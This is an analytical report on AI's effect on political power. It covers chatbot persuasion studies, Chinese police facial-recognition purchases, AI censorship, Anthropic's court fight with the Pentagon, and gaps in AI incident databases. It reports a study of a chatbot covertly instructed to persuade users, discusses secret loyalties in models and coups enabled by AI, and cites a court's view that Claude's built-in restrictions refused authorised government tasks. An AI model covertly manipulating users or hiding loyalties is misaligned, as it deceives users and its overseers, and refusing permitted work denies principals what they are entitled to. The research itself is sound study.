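The debaters had picked the issues they expected to argue best and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8 for the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

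AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants who were told more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

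The fourth experiment involved real money. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children asked participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An election campaign would therefore need to hold such conversations close to polling day or keep repeating them. Coup plotters would not need the effect to last as long, because officers deciding whom to obey only have to believe them for a few hours.

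### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Those participants had agreed to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that slips political arguments into conversations while people use it for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to it.

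For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues treated answers to a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as votes on a ballot proposal. A single open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Across a broader set of three questions, hidden persuasion had a statistically significant effect, but it was only about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

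This is consistent with the British results. The 21-point figure is a share of voters, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues reported points on a 0–100 scale. On that scale, the open conversation moved American opinion by about 12 points, close to the 13 points by which AI moved opinion in Britain. The two studies therefore found roughly the same effect once a persuasive conversation takes place, but they differ in how often such conversations happen.

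In ordinary use, the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic that fits easily into conversations about jobs and money, and partway through they added features that encouraged such conversations. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations, so it would have been much harder to introduce.

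Low reach explains only part of the gap. On the 0–100 scale, the hidden arguments moved opinion by about 1 point across everyone assigned to them and by about 2 points among those they actually reached, still far below 12. Passing remarks are also a weak form of persuasion, and the hidden conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open ones. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey.

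Even with this restrained effort, users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so Velez and colleagues expect that a company trying this would lose customers. They add that outsiders could detect such attempts by regularly auditing chatbots' answers.

Both protections depend on the country. Users can leave a chatbot only if they have another to switch to, so a government that licensed only one could use it to persuade them openly. Audits help only if someone is free to publish them. Researchers abroad could do so, but a censor might keep their findings from the people affected.

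Connectivity also matters. If hidden persuasion moved every AI user by 1 point, average opinion would shift by at least 0.5 points in countries where more than half the population uses AI, and by less than 0.1 points where under a tenth does. But a campaign could also reach people who have never opened a chatbot by having AI write to voters through a messaging app.

### The United States, Canada and Poland

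The best-known comparison between countries is *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Participants exchanged messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates in a national election. The table combines figures from Cornell University's account, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), and Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

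| Election | Time before the vote | Participants | Shift among people who had favoured the other candidate (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, president, 2024 | About two months | Over 2,300 | 3.9 towards Harris; 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump, depending on the account |
| Canada, parliament, 2025 | Final week | 1,530 | About 10 |
| Poland, president, 2025 | Final two weeks | 2,118 | About 10 |

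In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suggests that familiarity explains why Canadians and Poles moved so much further than Americans. He notes that Americans already knew both candidates very well and that their media saturate them with campaign coverage, whereas a Canadian campaign starts only shortly before the vote. Americans had therefore probably heard most of the arguments already and had less to learn from a chatbot.

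Polarisation is another possible reason, since few Harris supporters would consider voting for Trump whatever they read, but Polish politics is bitterly divided too, and Poles moved as far as Canadians. The type of election doesn't explain the difference much better, because the American and Polish votes were both for president and the Canadian one was for parliament. The timing doesn't explain it either, because voters should be firmer in the last week of a campaign than two months earlier.

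The topic may matter more than the country. Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that the effects there reached double digits. Americans were therefore about as easy to persuade as Canadians and Poles when the question wasn't Harris or Trump. A threefold difference between countries is hard to interpret when changing the question produces an equally large difference within one country.

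All three countries also hold competitive elections and have independent news media, and most of their people are online. A large gap in any of these three resilience factors therefore probably did not cause the difference.

If Rand is right that heavy coverage makes voters harder to move, chatbots should have more influence where people have heard little about a candidate. In a country with a controlled press, the lesser-known candidate is usually the challenger, since everyone has heard plenty about the president. An uncensored chatbot might then help the opposition most, much as 3G lowered approval more for governments that controlled newspapers and television. A chatbot under the government's control could instead tell voters only bad things about the challenger.

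When Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbots from citing facts, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Much of what a chatbot can cite about local politics comes from local news, so state media could affect its arguments as well as its answers to neutral questions.

Waldron reports that the shift towards Harris was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbots' advantage was smaller when Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models and ordinary campaign advertisements in the same American experiments, with 19,145 people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, they report that the chatbots moved opinion about 1.5 times as far as the advertisements.

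### Britain, America and India

Experiments of this kind in less free or less connected countries seem to be rare. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. India has a less free press and lower internet use than the other two. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About two-thirds discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them towards one option, and the rest read cards that favoured one option.

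Akbulut and colleagues compared how often people in each country changed their minds, signed a petition or gave up money. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. The researchers conclude that results from one region may not hold in another.

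That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparisons don't show whether AI was more or less persuasive in India than elsewhere. They combine people who talked to the AI with people who only read the cards, so they also reflect any general difference in how readily people sign petitions or spend a bonus. The policies differed too, and one of the Indian questions was about replacing farm subsidies with direct payments.

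The differences also went in both directions. On public policy and health, Indians were more willing to act on their final view, but they less often became more confident in a view they already held. Anyone measuring a country's "vulnerability to manipulation" would have to decide which of these outcomes to count.

India is also a democracy, so experiments there provide little evidence about dictatorships. Chen and Yang's work with Beijing students shows that experiments on political information were possible in China, at least before 2018.

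### Warnings and labels

Several experiments have tested ways to protect people from AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short warning before a conversation with a chatbot. It explained that developers or users can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect.

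In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found something similar with messages about political bias in chatbots. The strongest message reduced persuasion by 28%.

Knowing that a chatbot may have a motive seems to help people resist persuasion, but merely knowing where a message comes from doesn't seem to. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports that result from an experiment with 1,601 Americans. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 American adults that the chatbot they were debating was either American or Chinese. Participants at first trusted the one described as Chinese less, but its arguments persuaded them just as much. In countries that import their AI, a rule requiring companies to disclose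 a chatbot's nationality might therefore do little.

Knowing a chatbot's motive is only a partial defence. Participants in the American experiment on basic income could easily tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still changed their opinions a lot. It is also unclear how long a warning works, because Orchinik and Rand measured opinions straight after the conversation, only minutes after the warning. A public information campaign would need people to remember the warning weeks later, during a chat about something else.

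In the British study, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a single private conversation. This makes fact-checking difficult, because newspapers cannot correct conversations they never see the way they can correct a broadcast. Media-literacy training would also be difficult, because participants were bad at spotting false claims.

The effect of a warning depends on who issues it. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that fear of bias could also stop chatbots from correcting people's mistaken beliefs. A government that controls the press could exploit this by warning citizens that every foreign chatbot is biased. This might make accurate information less persuasive, by as much as the American warnings weakened one-sided arguments. Officials in a country with a free press could issue the same warning, but others could dispute it.

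### What the experiments hold constant

To isolate the effect of the treatment, the researchers in these experiments held constant many things that differ between countries.

Participants agreed to take part, usually for pay, and had to hold the conversation to finish the task. Those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Vargiu and Nai note that people outside a study see many competing messages and can ignore a source altogether. In the months before the 2026 midterm elections, only about 0.7% of conversations on a chatbot built by Velez and colleagues were about the elections.

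No rival campaign responded during the conversations, either. In the election experiments, chatbots could move people towards either candidate, so two campaigns with equally good AI might cancel out much of each other's effect. This could happen only where the opposition is allowed to campaign and an AI company is willing to supply it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government with power over those companies could do the same unless courts or regulators stopped it.

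None of these experiments tested whether institutional strength, press freedom or connectivity makes people more resistant to AI persuasion. Every participant was online, so connectivity hardly varied. Most of the experiments measured opinions straight after the conversation, before any newspaper could publish a reply, and none compared people who had a free press with similar people who did not. The experiments measured opinions and small donations, which institutions affect only indirectly. Institutions can protect a country without changing opinions, as when a court overturns a fraudulent election even though the fraudsters have persuaded half the voters.

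With three countries and three factors, a researcher can always find some combination of the factors that fits the results perfectly. Researchers would need to run the same experiment in dozens of countries, with the same kind of question in each, and the governments of the least free ones would probably refuse to allow it.

Varying one factor within a country would be more practical. Researchers could give a random half of their participants a few months of independent news, as Chen and Yang did in Beijing, and then have everyone talk to the same persuasive chatbot. If the group given independent news changed their views less, that would be direct evidence that a free press protects people against AI persuasion.

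## How governments already use AI, and what has restrained them

Police forces were buying facial-recognition AI years before chatbots could generate political arguments. Four economists used the contracts for these purchases in China to study whether AI helps an autocracy stay in power.

### Protest and facial recognition in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched records of local unrest and government purchases with new software from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts between 2013 and 2019. AI firms won 28,023 contracts from police and other public security bodies. One, signed in Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

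Unrest led police to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, the police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. They had bought only slightly more than usual beforehand, so they seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

Fast-growing cities might have had both more protests and larger police budgets. To rule out this explanation, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with police software. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures and their combinations for those that best predicted local unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Unrest explained by the weather raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The exact size is uncertain because the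 algorithm splits the data at random. Across 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24, still slightly above the result of the simple comparison.

It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced protest, since police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much protest the same kind of weather produced in different prefectures. The weather's effect was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI made no difference. The AI that hospitals, schools and banks bought also made no difference, which suggests that well-run local government alone does not explain the result.

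The evidence that AI reduced protest is weaker than the evidence that protest led to purchases. Police purchases are not close to random, as the weather is, so a more capable police force might both buy more AI and handle crowds better. The main estimate is also only marginally significant. Censors could have kept some protests out of the data, though the results were similar for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably don't treat alike.

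Police also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. Patrol officers have to face crowds and might refuse to hurt them. AI may therefore help a regime by discouraging protest and by reducing the number of officers it must rely on when people protest anyway.

### From police contracts to exports

The contracts also helped the firms. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest. Within two years, such a firm had released about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and it also released more products for commercial customers. It became three times as likely to begin exporting, though from a low base, since the data contain only 176 export deals.

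Beraja and colleagues use the term "AI-tocracy" for this cycle, in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's spending improves the AI. Their evidence ends around 2020, before police could buy today's language models. They did not claim that China's stability rested mainly on AI.

To trace exports, researchers used a bibliography on governments' purchases of AI surveillance in 75 countries. In 2015, for example, the Chinese company Huawei supplied a "safe city" system to Laos. Firms in democracies also sold such technology. Germany's Bosch equipped the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao in 2018, and Brazil's federal police acquired an Israeli product in 2020.

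A government does not need its own technology industry to police its people with AI. Its remaining obstacles are its budget and any resistance that courts, legislators and journalists can offer. Repression elsewhere also adds to a country's risk, because spending on controlling unrest in Chinese cities helped to pay for products that firms then sold abroad.

### The digital dictator's dilemma

AI that reads what people write has a problem that AI for recognising faces mostly avoids. People who fear punishment keep quiet or write in code, so a repressive government collects little honest text for training its systems. The more it represses, the worse those systems become, according to Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. (He is not the David Yang who co-wrote *AI-tocracy*.)

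An earlier version of the argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), called this the "digital dictator's dilemma". Yang tested it with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China, and found that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) described its writer's own earlier article in *Foreign Affairs*, which made a similar case, as a set of plausibility claims, and welcomed Yang's work as a real test.

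Repression also makes the remaining dissent harder to find, even if the AI gets no worse. Suppose the AI catches 95% of critical posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one post in 100 is critical, about half of the flagged posts are genuine criticism. If fear reduces the share of critical posts to one in 1,000, only about 9% of flagged posts are genuine, and the police spend most of their time on people who did nothing. That may not matter to a government that wants to frighten everyone, but it is a serious problem for one that wants to know who its opponents are.

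Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how internet users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and similar-sounding words to get past AI censors. It suggests that training the censors on posts from X or Facebook, where people write more freely, could help them catch this language. Free speech in one country would then improve censorship in another. Waight and colleagues found influence in the other direction, with China's scripted news affecting the answers that chatbots give abroad.

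The dilemma applies to speech much more than to faces. Frightened people may censor what they say, but cameras can still match their faces to the identity photographs the state already has. Yang's findings about speech can therefore be right alongside those of Beraja and colleagues in *AI-tocracy*, which is about identifying people in the street. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) combined both effects in the hypothesis that China's success in AI would depend on whether the data it gained from surveillance outweighed the creativity it lost to censorship.

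Newer models probably weaken part of the dilemma. As a doctoral student, Yang argued in an essay that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve it. But a general language model has already learnt many puns and euphemisms from text across the web, and a censor can describe a new target to it in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of examples. That should make it much better at catching coded criticism. It still cannot read what people never write down, so a ruler with such a model could censor very well and still be surprised by an uprising, unless people confide in a chatbot whose logs the government can read.

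This research describes no case of a company or a court stopping the police. Beraja and colleagues note that even China's most successful entrepreneurs are vulnerable to the ruling party, so a firm that refused a police contract would have little protection. Democracies use some of the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, cites sources on British police using facial recognition as well as on repression in Xinjiang. But companies in a democracy can refuse a government and take it to court, as an American company did in 2026.

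### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could select a target and fire without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these restrictions. Officials did not treat the restrictions as a security risk at the time, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

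That autumn the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

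On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

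Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei that they were very close to agreeing a contract.

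Civil servants carried out the president's order quickly. The government's purchasing agency and its personnel office acted the same day, a Friday. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of them in different courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
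|---|---|---|
| Law | Procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
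| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California court concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The court held that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but could not punish one for disagreeing. Officials had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but they later conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI. Their only remaining argument was that they didn't trust the company, largely because of its statements to the press. The court found it telling that officials kept negotiating with a supposed saboteur, and that agencies were soon discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

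The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, had broader wording to apply. In its *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court had examined one such case, in which a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Katsas added that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

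Anthropic said that it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The majority replied that the Pentagon would need newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. It added that what Anthropic did mattered under the law, however noble its motives might be. At the hearing in May, the judges in the majority had already discussed at length how unpredictable such models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

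Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the context of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects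 a rehearing because the full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November.

### Whom should military AI obey?

Both sides' concerns also appear in the research on AI-enabled coups. The Pentagon's concern resembled the danger of secret loyalties, and a government that takes this danger seriously has good reason to want suppliers it trusts. But there was no evidence that Anthropic had built secret loyalties into its models, and restrictions written into a contract are visible to the customer.

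Anthropic's worry was closer to an AI being loyal only to the head of the executive branch. A contract for "all lawful uses" may not prevent this, because the department using the AI decides first what is lawful, and a court may not review its decision for months. Where the law has not caught up with the technology, as Anthropic argued about surveillance, a legal use can still help someone entrench their power.

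The appeals ruling might also discourage companies from training military AI to refuse illegal orders, a safeguard that Davidson and colleagues recommend. A company that did this would use the same influence over the model's behaviour that the majority treated as a risk. The majority did not decide such a case, and it was concerned with tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised. But if a model wrongly refused a legal order, that would be the failure the Pentagon feared.

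### The "morally binding" commitment

Four days after the appeals ruling, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of each company's board review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

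Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). But someone other than the signatories can usually enforce a constitution. Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) points out that under this commitment, no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose penalties. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement, but did not say what powers it would have.

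Experts whom Rugaber and colleagues consulted disagreed about it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, thought it balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation instead. According to the text itself, turning its steps into law may eventually make sense.

The commitment could help against power concentration. An outside auditor might find a hidden loyalty, and a board committee might act on it if the chief executive does not control the board. But all four of its steps are for companies to take, and none limits what a government may ask a company's AI to do, which was the question in the Anthropic case.

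### AI and the practical limits on a president

Presidents have always needed people to carry out their decisions. In an October lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those constraints. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, the view that the president has full control over the executive branch. Even a president with that legal authority cannot read every file or check every official's work, but AI systems working for the president might be able to.

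On the day the companies made their commitment, the government launched a chatbot, America.gov, to help people use public services. Officials said it could soon take first-time passport applications without the in-person visit now required. Passport clerks do little to restrain a president, but much more would be at stake if AI replaced prosecutors and tax inspectors.

Human officials may already restrain presidents less than this argument assumes. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, they obeyed within days, and a court later found the order unlawful. But their compliance is poor evidence of what they would do if told to arrest legislators, because an official risks little by cancelling a software contract.

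Another reply is that judges and legislators can use AI as well. A small congressional staff might use it to check a huge department's records, and a court might get through a case faster. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches. However, the GSA belongs to the executive branch, and it suspended Anthropic's models on its own platform on the day of Trump's order. Courts and legislatures would be safer with suppliers that the president cannot cut off.

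AI also does not formally change the legal limits on a president, and the California ruling shows that a court can still enforce them. Rozenshtein's argument matters most for the period before such a ruling. If legal limits take months to enforce, practical limits have to restrain the president until then, and AI could remove them.

### Courts, Congress and companies as checks

The courts did examine the government's reasons, and one found them to be a pretext, but they moved slowly compared with events. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. That period ended at the start of September, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. In April the same court had declined to suspend the designation in the meantime because, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during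 an active military conflict". This supports the concern that courts that work well in normal times offer less protection in wartime.

The courts reached opposite results largely because Congress wrote "an adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other. The split does not show that only one court was independent. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the ruling, the D.C. Circuit said it had no quarrel with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. An index of judicial independence would not capture this difference in wording.

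Congress contributed mainly through the wording it had chosen for these laws years earlier. Hegseth notified several congressional committees of the designation, but his letters did not describe what milder measures he had considered. Görgen reports that on 28 September Amodei took ideas for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Courts can only interpret existing laws, but Congress could pass a new one that settles in advance what military AI must refuse to do.

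Companies are a weaker check than soldiers because a government looking for AI needs only one willing supplier. In the earlier model of a coup, the plotters needed everyone to cooperate, so a single refusal would stop them. If there are five suppliers and each independently refuses a dangerous request with probability 80%, the government will still find a willing one 67% of the time. If the threat of a designation lowers each supplier's chance of refusing to 50%, that rises to 97%. By comparison, a plot that needed five people who each refused with probability 80% would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

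The events of February fit this pattern. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that armed forces buy from several independent suppliers. This limits the damage from any one supplier's secret loyalty, but it also makes each supplier's refusal matter less. A law that applied to every supplier would avoid this problem.

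A free press and an active civil society helped make the dispute public. Newspapers reported both sides' positions while the negotiations were still under way. In the D.C. Circuit, outsiders filed 15 briefs in support of Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, and only one in support of the government. The majority still ruled for the government. Speaking to the press also counted against Anthropic, since Michael's memorandum listed its conduct in the press as part of the risk.

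We can't tell from one case how often these checks work. Nobody was trying to seize power, so we also can't tell how the same judges, officials and companies would behave if someone were. Conditions were unusually favourable for a challenge, because the company was rich and willing to give up government business and pay for two lawsuits. There is no comparable dispute from a country with weaker courts, and one reason may be that companies there don't expect to win and so never sue.

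Public disputes are also a biased sample of how companies respond when governments ask for something dangerous, because they happen only when a company refuses and the government persists. To learn how often companies refuse, researchers would need the contracts of suppliers who didn't object, which rarely end up in court because both sides are satisfied.

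## Where early AI harms have been recorded

Lists of AI harms have a similar bias. A harm is listed only if somebody notices it, traces it to an AI system and makes it public, which is easier where reporters can publish what they find. Counting incidents by country therefore can't test whether weak institutions make AI more harmful without some idea of how many harms go unlisted.

### Who compiles the records

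The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of AI systems that harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors check it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most of these people sent in articles about incidents that they had come across by chance.

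*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four people had reported about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. The eight news sites that supplied the most reports, led by the *Guardian*, were all British or American. The database at first held reports only in English, but it now accepts other languages and translates them by machine.

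The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events. Language models then pick out the events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards), and another model assigns each one a country. An older OECD note, *Event Registry data*, describes the articles as English-language, though recent entries include local stories from Bulgaria and Serbia.

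The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is much larger than the AI Incident Database (AIID) and much less selective. It had about 18,935 entries by 10 November 2026. The entries for that day and the day before include Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast of job losses in Germany. The OECD doesn't verify the news reports that the entries are based on.

AIID has no field for the country of an incident, but a third collection, AIAAIC, does. Agarwal and Nene found that 46.9% of its 905 incidents were in the United States, 6.5% in the United Kingdom, 5.9% in China and 2.3% in India. Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, close to a fifth of the world's population, but in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, Iradukunda (2026) puts Africa's share of records since 2020 at about 1.3% in AIM and 4.2% in AIID.

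News coverage of AI is just as uneven. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used English keywords to collect 42,853 articles about AI, of which 43% came from the United States. Nigeria supplied 2.2% and China 1.3%, so a database built from such articles would contain more about Nigeria than about China.

### Why a free press produces more recorded harms

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and tell a person who will report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and judge that it fits. Because the losses multiply, modest differences at each filter can produce a large difference in how many harms are recorded. Suppose five of these filters each let through 80% of cases in one country and 55% in another. About 33% of the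 first country's harms would reach the database, compared with 5% of the second's.

Press freedom affects several of the filters. A reporter may both recognise the cause and publish it. Sources talk more readily if they don't expect the police to come looking for them. Courts and legislatures also help, because lawsuits and inquiries produce documents that reporters can read.

This matters most when the state itself causes the harm. The *AI Incident Roundup* for early 2026 (Atherton, 2026) describes five new AIID cases involving state authority, including a woman jailed for months after a suspected facial-recognition error. Four happened in the United States and one in England. Chinese police also rely heavily on facial recognition and have surely arrested the wrong person at times, but a Chinese newspaper would run a serious risk by saying so.

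Atherton, an editor of the database, has also shown how much a determined search can change the record. After seeing reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's elections, Atherton searched the local press, working backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 incidents Atherton lists for May to July 2026 are from Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Atherton warns that this does not mean Kosovo suffers a tenth of the world's AI harms, and says that media abroad had given many of these cases little or no attention.

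Kosovo also had a local press to search. The same effort in Turkmenistan would probably have turned up very little, whatever had happened there.

### Forty records and five records

Suppose a database has records of 40 harmful incidents from one country and five from another. If it captures 80% of incidents in the first country and 5% in the second, the true numbers are 50 and 100, so the second country has twice as many incidents despite having an eighth as many records.

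But if the database captured 10% of harms in the second country, the true number there would also be 50. The ranking of the two countries depends on the reporting rates, which nobody has measured.

Epidemiologists can estimate such rates with a method called capture-recapture, which compares two lists of the same thing. Suppose one list has 20 cases, another has 15, and 10 cases are on both. The second list includes half of the cases on the first, so it probably includes half of all cases, which makes about 30 in total. This works only if the lists are independent. AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same news stories, so they would overlap too much and the estimated total would be too low. The method would also miss harms that no newspaper could print, because they would be on neither list.

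Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare a source with itself over time, since a bias that stays the same largely cancels out. That is sensible for the United States from one year to the next, but it would fail in a country where the government was closing newspapers. If harms there rose from 50 to 60 while the reporting rate fell from 80% to 40%, the number of records would drop from 40 to 24, and the country would appear to have become safer.

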